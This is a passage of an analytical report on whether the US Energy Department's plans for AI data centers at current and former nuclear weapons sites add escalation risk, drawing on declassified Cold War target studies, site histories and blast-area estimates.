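# AI data centers at nuclear weapons sites already on target lists: do they add escalation risk?

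## Which nuclear weapons sites are getting AI data centers?

The US Department of Energy designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Since 2025 it has been offering private companies land at current and former weapons sites for AI data centers, often with new power plants alongside. These data centers are huge buildings full of specialized chips for training and running AI. The largest project is planned for southern Ohio, in and around a closed uranium plant.

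Some of these sites have long been seen as likely targets in a nuclear war. Whether AI data centers there add to the danger of such a war is disputed, and the answer depends partly on which sites are involved, what work continues there, how much computing the developers plan, and how far along the projects are.

### Weapons sites, targets and thresholds

The *nuclear weapons complex* consists of the Energy Department laboratories, plants and reservations that design, make and maintain US nuclear warheads, or once did. The missiles, bombers and submarines that carry the warheads belong to the armed forces and are not part of it. Most of the sites date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, or from the early Cold War. Each handled a particular step of the work. Enrichment plants raised the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.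 Reactors made plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's explosive power. Other plants turned the metals into parts, and workers at Pantex, in Texas, assembled the warheads.

Several of those steps ended decades ago because the United States had all the plutonium and weapons-grade uranium it wanted. But half of any stock of tritium decays in about twelve years, so technicians have to keep refilling the warheads with it for as long as the country keeps them. A site that looks like a Cold War relic can therefore still do work that the arsenal depends on.

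A *nuclear target set* comprises the places that a state's war plans mark for nuclear attack, grouped by type, such as missile silos, command posts or warhead factories. Strategists broadly distinguish attacks on forces ("counterforce") from attacks on industry and cities ("countervalue"). A counterforce attack targets silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and the headquarters that direct them, to limit what can be fired back. Speed matters a great deal because the attack can't destroy missiles in their silos once they have launched. A countervalue attack targets what a society needs to live and keep fighting, and governments threaten it mainly as a deterrent.

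Warhead plants don't fit neatly into either category. Destroying one doesn't reduce the number of weapons the enemy can fire that day, but it can keep the enemy from repairing or rebuilding its arsenal afterwards. A plant might well be a target in a plan for all-out nuclear war, yet destroying it would offer an attacker little in the first hours of a smaller conflict.

The *nuclear threshold* is the line between fighting without nuclear weapons and using them. A *sub-threshold attack* is any hostile act that doesn't cross this line, such as breaking into a computer network, cutting a power line, flying a drone into a transformer, or hitting a building with a conventional missile. Some writers use the term only for acts too small to start a war. In the wider sense that matters for data centers, even a conventional missile strike that kills hundreds of people is sub-threshold.

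*Escalation risk* is the chance that a crisis or a limited attack grows into nuclear use. It differs from the chance that a particular site gets hit once a nuclear war is under way, which can be high even where escalation risk is low. *Added risk* is the difference in escalation risk between two stated situations, such as Savannah River with and without a data center.

### How the Energy Department chose the sites

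The program began in April 2025, when the department identified 16 federal sites that could take data centers and asked companies what they would want from the sites. The list included civilian physics laboratories as well as Pantex and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs. The department hoped to start construction by the end of 2025 and have computers running by the end of 2027, according to Roll Call's *DOE using its own land to help pair AI centers, nuclear reactors*.

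On July 24, 2025, the Department of Energy cut its list of 16 sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the effort as a way to "accelerate the next Manhattan Project". Portsmouth, in Ohio, was not among the four but has since overtaken all of them.

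Federal land is attractive partly because projects there could move faster. Brian Smith, who directs reactor development at Idaho National Laboratory, told Roll Call that the department could help developers get permits there without worrying about state or local jurisdiction. Old weapons sites also tend to have the electricity and water supplies a data center needs, because enriching uranium took enormous amounts of both. The department says Paducah already has transmission lines, a water supply, fiber connections and open land. Companies are meant to provide the money. In Idaho, for example, the department asked applicants to pay for, build, operate and eventually dismantle everything themselves.

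The first schedule has not held. The earliest date that any developer now gives for working computers is 2028, at Portsmouth.

### Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho

Savannah River covers 310 square miles. According to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), the government built it in the 1950s to make tritium and plutonium, with five reactors and two chemical separation plants, and it produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988. The site no longer produces plutonium, but crews there still extract and purify tritium and load it into the containers that go into US warheads. News coverage of the data center tends to describe this weapons role in the past tense. The government has also been building a factory there for plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. Of the sites with a live data center project, Savannah River is the only one where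 the computers would share a reservation with current warhead work.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department in charge of warheads, is responsible for the project on the government side. On July 20, 2026, it picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, gas-fired at first and nuclear later. (A utility rule of thumb is that a gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes.) There is no lease yet. The NNSA's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) states that any agreement is subject to further negotiation, permits, and safety and security evaluations.

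Oak Ridge is the other of the four sites with a large role in today's arsenal. Its K-25 plant, now gone, enriched uranium for atomic bombs during the Second World War. Across the reservation, the Y-12 plant still makes and refurbishes the uranium parts of warheads and stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium.

In October 2025 the department asked for data center proposals on two Oak Ridge parcels, neither of them at Y-12. One was a 95-acre tract west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The other was 150 acres at the industrial park that has replaced K-25, including 83 acres of a national historical park. Companies responded, but in August 2026 a department spokesman said it was turning the proposals down for now to concentrate on finishing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The spokesman gave no other reason,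 and said the department had not yet decided whether Oak Ridge's future missions would include large data centers.

Idaho is at the edge of the weapons complex, which makes it the hardest of the five sites to classify. It never made warheads, and its main work today is reactor research and handling the navy's used reactor fuel. But for about four decades, workers there dissolved used fuel, much of it from navy ships, to recover highly enriched uranium, some of which fueled the Savannah River reactors that made plutonium and tritium.

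The site is also very large, at 890 square miles by Idaho National Laboratory's figure. The Department of Energy has set aside about 44,000 acres, or roughly 8 percent of the site, for AI projects. It issued the program's first call to developers in *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), with first applications due on November 7, 2025. It planned to make its selections by December 19 of that year, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The outcome is unclear, and neither a size nor a developer for an Idaho data center is firmly established.

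### Paducah and Portsmouth

Paducah and Portsmouth both enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that let the lighter isotope through slightly faster. Paducah did the early stages and sent much of its product to other plants. Portsmouth could enrich uranium to weapons grade, and later made fuel for the navy and for power stations. Neither site does weapons work now. Paducah shut in 2013, and the department expects its cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Portsmouth's diffusion plant stopped enriching uranium in 2001 and is also being demolished and cleaned up, although a private company, Centrus, runs centrifuges elsewhere on the site to make reactor fuel.

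The Paducah project dates from July 29, 2026. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus for AI and high-performance computing. The utility company NextEra Energy is to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the campus. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and completion in 2031. At the time, Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement. The department did not name the AI company or companies that will use the campus, so it is hard to judge how much a rival government would care about it.

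The tenant at Portsmouth is known, and it is one of the leading AI developers. The project became public on March 20, 2026, when officials broke ground with SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank group. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a planned 10-gigawatt data center with 10 gigawatts of new generation, 9.2 of them from gas. It says the center could have dedicated support for advanced research, including national security research. In June the Permitting Council (2026), a federal body that coordinates approvals for big construction projects, called it a "frontier training AI data center", meaning one for building the most advanced AI models, not only running finished ones.

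In August, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, said it had secured about 8 gigawatts at the site under a 20-year lease, to train its most advanced models and serve its products. This may not conflict with the 10-gigawatt figure, because OpenAI counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment, not the power used for cooling and other systems. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032, subject to permits, power and financing.

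Much of the Portsmouth complex may stand outside the old weapons site, which matters for any argument that the computers will be inside an existing target. SB Energy is leasing federal land, and the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) describes a first phase on 189 acres of the reservation. But when SB Energy asked the Permitting Council for help, it placed the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. For *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, the local reporter Salley (2026) reviewed state permit applications and SB Energy's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The filing describes 17 buildings under contract, with about 8,024 megawatts of computing capacity, and places most of the buildings off the department's property. Salley also warns that the records do not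 show final approval for every facility, or that full-scale construction is under way.

The table gives the position of all five sites as of early December 2026.

| Site | Past weapons role | Weapons role today | Planned computing | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Made plutonium and tritium | Processes tritium for warheads; plutonium pit factory under construction | 1 gigawatt | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease; no final lease announced |
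| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriched uranium; made warhead parts | Y-12 makes uranium parts and stores weapons-grade uranium | None at present | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Recovered enriched uranium from used fuel | No warhead work; handles used navy fuel | No firm figure; about 44,000 acres identified | Applications invited September 2025; outcome unclear |
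| Paducah, Kentucky | Enriched uranium, mostly the early stages | None; closed and under cleanup | 1.8 gigawatts | Brookfield and NextEra chosen, July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Enriched uranium to weapons grade | None; diffusion plant closed and under cleanup | About 8 gigawatts of computing equipment | Ground broken March 2026; OpenAI signed August 2026; some permits pending |

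Portsmouth accounts for roughly three quarters of the planned computing capacity that has a stated size, using either of the two figures given for the site. Paducah accounts for most of the rest. Neither site still does any work for the arsenal. The only live project beside active warhead work, at Savannah River, is the smallest and has no final lease.

### Two views of the risk

One view is that the data centers change little because the sites are already on target lists. An enemy set on nuclear war would hit the important weapons sites with or without new computers, and the weapons complex has housed some of the government's most powerful supercomputers for decades.

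The other view is that the main worry is a non-nuclear attack. The Department of Energy says publicly, in *Powering America's AI Future*, that the nation leading in AI controls "military power". A rival that believes this has a reason to attack the computers with sabotage, cyberattacks or conventional missiles, a reason it did not have when the site held only a warhead plant or a cleanup crew. Officials in Washington who saw explosions at a place they associate with nuclear weapons could then mistake the strike for the start of an attack on the arsenal.

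## What shows that these sites are nuclear targets?

No Soviet, Russian or Chinese target list that names US weapons plants has become public, so the claim that these sites are already targets is an inference. It is much better supported for some sites than for others.

An actual war plan would be the best evidence. In December 2015 the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified government records, posted what it called the most detailed list of nuclear targets ever declassified. The American list dates from 1956 and covers the Soviet bloc and China. The Archive's researchers knew of nothing comparable for any other period of the Cold War. Outsiders have to infer Russia's and China's current targets from official statements, the recollections of retired officials, other countries' intelligence estimates and the makeup of Russian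 and Chinese forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* describes the results as "educated assumptions" and notes that people generally have no way of knowing whether they live near a likely target.

The available evidence is indirect. Soviet officers' writings come closest to the attacker's own view, but they describe the targets they would hit first only in broad categories. US officials' estimates of how a Soviet attack would go are more specific, but they show what those officials feared, which may differ from the actual Soviet plans. American planners also ranked Soviet warhead plants as targets, but this is evidence of Soviet targeting only if both sides thought alike.

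### What Soviet officers wrote

The CIA's *Soviet Doctrine for Nuclear Strikes on Command and Communications Systems* (December 1975) reviewed almost two decades of Soviet military writing, some of it from restricted journals. It found that the ranking of targets hardly changed over that time. The enemy's nuclear forces came first, and the headquarters and communications that directed them came second.

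Factories appear lower down and in vaguer terms. Marshal Krylov, who commanded the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, wrote in 1967 that strikes would simultaneously hit the enemy's armed forces, centers of government and "military-industrial centers". Destroying them all would, among other things, "deprive the enemy of the opportunity to conduct extended combat operations".

Krylov's statement makes it likely that Soviet planners had US weapons plants on their target lists, because a warhead plant is a military-industrial center. But so is a shipyard or a tank factory, so the statement gives no reason to think planners ranked weapons plants near the top.

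Soviet writing on missile submarines offers slightly more direct evidence, because it proposed production sites as targets. Submarines at sea were hard to find, so writers in the mid-1960s proposed also hitting their bases, their control systems and the yards that built them. For American missiles that could launch from their silos at short notice, however, they proposed other targets. Major General Anureyev argued in 1967 for attacking the systems that controlled the missiles. The CIA analysts found the Soviet discussion too limited and imprecise to show what effect it had on real plans.

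### What US officials expected

In 1953 a subcommittee of the National Security Council estimated how much damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States by mid-1955. To do this, it had to invent a plausible Soviet attack plan. The resulting *Summary Evaluation of the Net Capability of the USSR* assumes that the Soviet Union would have about 120 atomic weapons in mid-1953 and 300 in mid-1955, each more than five times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

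The subcommittee calculated that, allowing for bombers lost on the way, the Soviets would have to send 17 of these weapons in 1953 and 41 in 1955 to knock out 90 percent of US atomic production. Each figure was about one-seventh of the estimated stockpile for that year. The number needed for aircraft engines, oil refining and a key fuel additive rose by 40 to 50 percent over the same two years, presumably because US air defenses were improving. The atomic figure more than doubled, and a likely reason is that the country was opening new plants at the time, including Savannah River, Paducah and Portsmouth.

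The subcommittee doubted that such an attack would justify the bombs it required. It wrote that hitting the factories that made atomic weapons "would be effective only after existing stocks were exhausted". It also judged the stored weapons almost impossible to destroy from the air, so the United States could still use them after an attack.

The subcommittee's hypothetical attack plans reflect this reasoning, as the table shows.

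| Assumed use of Soviet weapons | Mid-1953 | Mid-1955 |
|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomber forces worldwide | 46 | 89 |
| US population, industrial and control centers | 62, on 31 centers | 151, on 50 centers |
| Reserve | 12 | 60 |

The plan for 1953 does not mention weapons plants. The plan for 1955 adds "thermonuclear weapon production facilities" to the second group of targets but does not name them. Savannah River, which made tritium, is an obvious candidate. The later plan may include these plants because the Soviets would have more bombs to spare by then, or because there would be more plants to hit.

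Later official exercises assumed much heavier attacks but give less evidence that warhead plants were targets. The National Security Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1958) describes a simulated surprise attack in 1961 in which 553 Soviet weapons exploded in or near the continental United States. Of these, 398 hit military targets, 87 hit non-military ones and the rest missed. A warhead plant could belong in either group. An attacker with that many weapons would have had little reason to spare the plants, but the totals don't show whether the exercise included them.

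In June 1959 a congressional subcommittee held five days of hearings on an imagined attack with 263 bombs. The targets were 70 key cities and 154 military bases, according to Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack*. James Gavin, a retired general who had run the Army's research, wrote to the subcommittee that its assumptions were "entirely realistic" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, 1959). These target categories are also too broad to show whether a particular plant was a target.

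The most recent of these official estimates is *Nuclear Attack Planning Base* (1987), in which FEMA, the federal disaster agency, estimated blast, fire and radiation in each county. American officials chose the targets in this estimate, as they did in the others, and they tended to choose places they valued themselves, so the county figures are not a Soviet target map.

### Guns around the plants

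Early in the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the weapons plants, studied the hazards an atomic attack would create at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State. In the 1950s, the Army also posted anti-aircraft guns around some of the plants.

Hanford and Savannah River are the usual examples of defended plants, but a reliable list is hard to find. *Protecting America* (Salmon, 2011), a survey of Cold War sites for the National Park Service, reports that the Defense Department never compiled a single inventory of them. It deals mainly with missile bases, radars and command centers and largely leaves out the weapons complex. Without a reliable list, the guns are poor evidence that Paducah, Portsmouth or Idaho in particular is a target.

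Where the Army did post anti-aircraft guns, they are some evidence that the site was a target, because guns were scarce. The National Security Council subcommittee expected many potential target areas to have none even in 1955, so a plant that got some had presumably been given priority over other places. But those priorities reflected Washington's view of the threat from bombers. The guns were useless against the ballistic missiles that soon followed, so their presence in the 1950s is little evidence of what was on target lists in later decades.

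### How Americans ranked the Soviet plants

The list that the National Security Archive posted in 2015 came from Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's long-range bombers. SAC's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (June 1956) sets out how many nuclear weapons its planners would need for a war in 1959. The bombers would first destroy Soviet "air power" and only then attack the rest of the economy.

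The planners defined air power broadly, including the "atomic industry" as well as bomber bases, missile sites, command centers, stores of atomic weapons and the aircraft industry. The study's tables list atomic industry third in the first-priority group, behind atomic forces and defense forces and ahead of control centers. This may not have been the order of attack, since SAC gave each target its own priority number. But targets in the first group were to get the most powerful bombs available, which the National Security Archive puts at 1.7 to 9 megatons, or up to about 600 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The planners wanted a 90 percent chance of flattening every building above ground. They intended to hit ordinary heavy industry in the second phase, with smaller bombs.

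This is the best evidence that a nuclear power's planners put warhead plants near the top of a target list, but the study was a request for weapons, so the command had a strong reason to find targets for them. The Archive also notes that the lists were not final.

In the study, SAC wanted the factories destroyed in the opening phase. The National Security Council subcommittee had concluded three years earlier that attacking them would have little effect until the existing bombs ran out.

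Much of the difference is probably due to the number of bombs available. The subcommittee was imagining an enemy with only 120, so every bomb dropped on an enrichment plant left one fewer for an airfield. SAC was planning for 3,400 separate points of impact, and the US stockpile was growing from about 2,400 weapons in 1955 to more than 12,000 in 1959, so its planners didn't have to choose between plants and airfields.

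NRDC's *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* is a second piece of mirror evidence. It is part of a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group with its own nuclear weapons specialists. The specialists had no access to the real war plan, so they approximated one of the plan's main options, a strike on Russia's nuclear forces that avoided cities where possible. The full attack used 1,124 to 1,289 warheads against eight types of target, one of which was the laboratories and plants that designed and made Russian warheads.

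That complex was spread over eleven cities, ten of them closed to outsiders. The model assigned it 29 warheads of 100 kilotons each, or between 2 and 3 percent of the total. Counting only blast effects, the analysts calculated about 350,000 casualties, including 147,000 deaths. Using a second method that also included mass fires, they estimated about 370,000 deaths.

This part of the attack was meant to end Russia's ability to design and produce warheads. The NRDC analysts believed that the eleven cities had been among the top US targets in the Cold War, and that "no doubt many or all remain on the target list today". This was an expert judgment, and they had no leaked list to support it, but they did have a 1989 NATO handbook with separate target categories for reactors that made weapons material, plants that produced uranium-235 or lithium, workshops for warhead components, and sites for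 assembly and storage.

The United States had plants of all these kinds, and their locations were public. *U.S. Nuclear Warhead Facility Profiles* (Cochran, Arkin and colleagues, 1987), a guide that anyone could buy, covers Savannah River, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, the Idaho plant that recovered uranium from used fuel, and the enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth. A Soviet planner who wanted to target the US complex as SAC had planned to target the Soviet one could easily have found these sites.

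The mirror argument is weak where it assumes that Soviet planners wanted to target these sites. The CIA analysts provided some support for this assumption when they noted that around 1960 Soviet officers described NATO's plans for a European war in much the same terms as their own. But those officers were comparing plans for Europe, and only from the Soviet side. Their comparison doesn't show that Moscow ranked factories in Tennessee or South Carolina as SAC ranked their Soviet equivalents.

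### Why a warhead factory can wait

Silos and bomber bases are urgent targets because their missiles and bombers can leave before an attack arrives. In the NRDC model, the attack on Russian silos used only ballistic missiles because bombers and cruise missiles would have arrived too late. American bombers in the 1950s could also escape, but more slowly. The National Security Council subcommittee estimated that the Air Force could move 65 percent of its atomic bombers to other airfields with two hours' warning, and 85 percent with six hours' warning. Command posts are urgent targets too, because without them the order to fire back may never reach the forces. Soviet doctrine called for destroying the top of the US command structure at the start of a war.

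A warhead factory can't be moved, and the warheads it is working on won't reach the forces for months at least. An attacker therefore loses almost nothing by destroying it on the third day of a war instead of in the first hour. The NRDC analysts judged that even Russia's warhead storage sites, which hold finished weapons, were not urgent targets. Factories are less urgent still because the warheads there aren't ready to use.

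How much a factory matters depends on how long the war lasts. In the official exercise of 1958, the nuclear exchange ended after 30 hours, too soon for anything Savannah River or Y-12 could have produced in that time to make a difference. The plants matter if a war lasts until stocks run low, or if both countries survive and begin to rearm. A country can rebuild its arsenal if it can still make plutonium pits and refill its warheads with tritium. Otherwise, its arsenal will decline over several years as the tritium decays.

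Even so, an attacker would not necessarily hit the factories last. Krylov wrote of striking forces and industry simultaneously, and SAC put atomic industry in its first phase. An attacker with plenty of missiles can fire at everything at once, but one with few has to omit some targets, and can omit factories more easily than silos.

### What still holds in 2026

Russia has far fewer warheads to assign to targets than the Soviet Union had. In 2001 the NRDC analysts estimated that Russia had about 6,000 warheads deployed on its long-range forces. New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian long-range weapons, capped each side at 1,550.

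The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos. If Russian planners assigned two warheads to each, as the NRDC model did for Russian silos, they would use about 800, more than half of the treaty limit of 1,550. Weapons plants require far fewer. The model used 29 warheads for the whole Russian complex, so even a force of 1,550 could cover the few American plants that still do warhead work. Smaller arsenals therefore only slightly weaken the case that those plants are targets, but they weaken it much more for places of marginal value.

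New START expired in February 2026, so no treaty now stops Russia from loading more warheads onto its existing missiles. If it does, it could again spare warheads for marginal targets.

China's targeting is harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists lists China among the countries that rarely discuss their targeting plans in public, and describes its nuclear buildup as one of the main reasons the debate over targeting has revived. A small force meant for retaliation would probably have few warheads to spare for factories. A larger one could cover lower-priority targets, but no public evidence shows that Chinese planners have chosen to do this.

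Plant closures matter more than any of this. If the purpose of hitting a weapons plant is to stop future production, an attacker has little reason to hit Paducah or Portsmouth's diffusion plant, neither of which produces anything now.

The closed plants at Paducah and Portsmouth might still be targets for two reasons. First, planners may be slow to remove old targets. The NRDC model included some reactors that Russia had already shut down, although other weapons work continued at those sites and none continues at Paducah or Portsmouth. Second, a private company still enriches uranium for reactor fuel at Portsmouth, and a cautious planner might think the United States could convert that work to weapons use in a long rivalry.

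### How strong the premise is at each site

The evidence that these sites are already nuclear targets is strong for some of the five and weak for others.

| Site | Strength of the premise | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | Strong | Handles tritium for every US warhead that uses it; a pit factory is under construction |
| Oak Ridge | Strong for Y-12, weaker for the rest of the reservation | Y-12 makes uranium parts and stores weapons-grade uranium |
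| Idaho National Laboratory | Moderate | Recovered uranium for the weapons program in the Cold War; still handles the navy's used fuel |
| Portsmouth | Weak | Weapons work has ended; some private enrichment remains |
| Paducah | Weak | All enrichment has ended |

Even a "strong" grade here means a strong inference, based on the work that Savannah River and Y-12 do today, how American planners treated similar Soviet plants, and the fact that the subcommittee included thermonuclear plants in its imagined attack for 1955. A Russian planner who wanted to stop the United States from rebuilding its arsenal could hardly leave out either plant. At Oak Ridge, though, the grade applies to Y-12, and neither of the parcels that the Energy Department offered for data centers was at Y-12.

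Idaho's grade could reasonably be lower. The site does no warhead work, and handling used navy fuel would do little to keep submarines at sea during a war. It is also so large that a strike on one working area could leave a data center many miles away undamaged.

The case that Paducah and Portsmouth are nuclear targets is mostly historical. Both would have been sensible targets in 1960, when they were enriching uranium for a fast-growing arsenal. An attacker would probably target them today only if it had an outdated list, a very large surplus of warheads, or a new reason to destroy them. But these two closed plants have the largest data center projects in the program, and nearly all of the planned computing capacity that has a stated size. The link to an old target is even weaker at Portsmouth, because most of the buildings under contract would stand on private land outside the federal site.

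## Why might the data centers add little risk?

People who think the data centers add little risk can point to more than target lists. They can argue that an all-out war would destroy the sites anyway, that the weapons laboratories have run powerful computers for decades, that a big data center is a target wherever it is built, and that attackers are more cautious around nuclear weapons. Each argument is partly right, but none covers every site or every kind of attack.

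### In an all-out war, the site is lost anyway

If Russia launched a full nuclear attack on the United States and had Savannah River on its target list, it would strike the site for its tritium and pit factory, whether or not there was a data center nearby. The computers would hardly be worth a separate warhead, because the grid would fail, few staff would be left to run them, and nobody would be supplying spare parts. In this scenario, the data center would add almost nothing to the harm, including for people living near the site.

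One objection is that the larger reservations are so big that a strike on the weapons work could miss the computers. Blast tables often mark severe damage at 5 pounds per square inch above normal air pressure, which destroys most houses. A 1-megaton warhead exploded high enough to spread its blast widely produces this pressure out to about 4.4 miles, an area of roughly 61 square miles. Blast distance grows with the cube root of explosive power, so a 100-kiloton warhead, the size in the NRDC model of an attack on Russia's weapons complex, produces the same pressure out to about 2 miles, an area of 13 square miles.

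| Federal site | Approximate area (square miles) | Share inside the severe blast area, 100 kilotons | Share inside the severe blast area, 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 890 | 1.5% | 7% |
| Savannah River | 310 | 4% | 20% |
| Paducah | 6 | Nearly all | All |
| Portsmouth | 6 | Nearly all | All |

A warhead aimed at Savannah River's tritium buildings could therefore leave a data center ten miles away standing, although fallout might keep everyone out of it. An attacker who wanted to be sure of destroying both would need a second warhead. At Paducah or Portsmouth, a single warhead could destroy the old plant and most of the computers, including many of those planned for private land beside the Portsmouth site. But an attacker has less reason to hit these two sites today than any of the others. So the claim that the computers would be destroyed anyway is doubtful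 at both the large sites and the small ones.

This objection is fairly minor, since a data center that survives a nuclear war without electricity is of little use. A more serious problem is that the argument covers only all-out war. A data center barely changes the chance of a strike on Savannah River once a nuclear war is under way, but escalation risk is about whether such a war starts. That risk could rise if the computers gave a rival a reason for sabotage or a missile strike that it would not otherwise attempt.

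The argument also doesn't cover a small nuclear war. An attacker firing only a few weapons would probably not target a warhead factory, but it might target a data center there if the US military was using the data center's AI systems to fight the war. In that case, the data center could lead to a nuclear strike on a site that would otherwise not have been hit.

### The laboratories already have supercomputers

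The nuclear weapons complex has housed some of the world's fastest computers for most of its history. In the 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories had the first machine to pass a trillion calculations per second, and in 2008 Los Alamos had the first to pass a thousand trillion. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, and since then its scientists have relied on simulations to judge whether aging warheads would still work.

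The fastest of the current machines is El Capitan, in California at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs warheads. It runs at about 1.8 exaflops, or 1.8 quintillion calculations per second. In November 2026 it came second to China's LineShine in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Frontier, an open-science machine on the Oak Ridge reservation, came third.

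Los Alamos researchers use a smaller machine, Venado, to run OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, should be running at Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026).

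Rival governments have known for decades about the advanced computers at nuclear weapons labs such as Livermore and Los Alamos, and no public record shows any of them physically attacking one. If advanced computing beside nuclear weapons work were enough to provoke an attack, then long before OpenAI signed a lease in Ohio, those labs would have been tempting targets.

But the laboratories' machines are far smaller than the planned data centers. El Capitan has about 45,000 processors, each roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100 chip at the arithmetic that AI models mostly use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million H100s, according to a Chinese report on the TOP500 supercomputer ranking (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). El Capitan would be about 0.3 percent of that.

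An H100 and its share of the surrounding server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so the 8 gigawatts planned for Portsmouth could run about six million H100s. That equals around 40 percent of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide today, although the world total will be much larger by 2032, when OpenAI expects to finish. OpenAI will also have more efficient chips by then, so the site's capacity will probably exceed that of six million H100s. Even the 1-gigawatt project at Savannah River, the smallest with a stated size, could have roughly 15 times the computing capacity of El Capitan.

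A rival would also gain something different by destroying the new data centers. El Capitan serves the stockpile, and losing it would slow research on existing warheads, which would still work in the meantime. Venado runs models that OpenAI has already trained, so losing it would inconvenience Los Alamos but hardly slow OpenAI. OpenAI plans to train its most advanced models at Portsmouth, so a government that feared falling behind in AI would have a reason to attack Portsmouth that it never had for attacking Livermore.

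The laboratories' long record without an attack is weak evidence about the new projects because it comes from a time when the government owned many of the most powerful computers and used them mainly for science and weapons. Companies now buy most of the new hardware. Shilov (2026) reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the November supercomputer ranking had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, while AI data centers were taking the chips.

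Most of the record also comes from sites outside the data center program. Of the program's five sites, only Oak Ridge has one of the leading supercomputers, and the Energy Department has turned down the data center proposals there for now. Savannah River, Paducah and Portsmouth have never had a leading supercomputer.

The difference between the two kinds of computer may shrink. CSIS notes that the laboratories can use their simulations to produce scientific data for training AI models, and Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million to work on such models with industry. If this work succeeds, machines like El Capitan will matter more to the AI race. That would make Livermore and Los Alamos more attractive targets without making Portsmouth less attractive.

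### A data center is a target wherever it stands

OpenAI and its competitors are going to build large data centers somewhere, even if they can't use federal land. The fair comparison for Savannah River may therefore be with the same computers in another county. A rival country that wants to destroy those computers will want to do so in either place. Savannah River has armed guards, miles of empty land around its buildings, and neighbors who have lived with the danger since the 1950s. Putting the data center there could avoid making a target of a community that has never been one.

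Building at existing targets could spare new communities from becoming targets. This is a good argument about who gets hurt, and it has some force at Savannah River. It is much weaker at Paducah and Portsmouth, where the danger has probably faded and a data center would make an old target community a target again.

The argument also has little bearing on escalation risk. A missile that hits a data center beside a shopping mall may kill more people than one that hits a data center at Savannah River, but nobody in Washington would mistake the strike near the mall for the start of an attack on the nuclear arsenal. If building at a weapons site makes that mistake more likely, sparing one community from a conventional attack could slightly raise the risk of nuclear war for everyone else.

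### The reverse case in Ypsilanti Township

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos want to put weapons computing in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, where there is no weapons plant. They plan a $1.25 billion research computing center on a 124-acre site. It would start at 50 megawatts and could grow to 100. The university describes a 240,000-square-foot federal building for work that includes classified research, beside a much smaller academic building.

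Salem (2026) reported in *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* that a Los Alamos spokesperson confirmed the center would support research on nuclear weapons and plutonium pits. The university says this research includes simulations to check that the existing stockpile stays safe and reliable. It also says that no one will make weapons or keep nuclear materials at the center.

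Many residents object to the noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, as people do near other data centers. The township's leaders also fear an attack. At a board meeting in March 2026, the township attorney, Douglas Winters, said the project had put a "big bulls eye target" on the whole township. He pointed out that Iranian drones had disabled Amazon's servers in the Middle East during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, according to 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter*.

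At the same meeting, a trustee, Karen Lovejoy Roe, asked why Los Alamos didn't put the center "where you're going to build the plutonium pits", in South Carolina (at Savannah River) or New Mexico. Roe was arguing for using a site already at risk, which would spare the community she represented.

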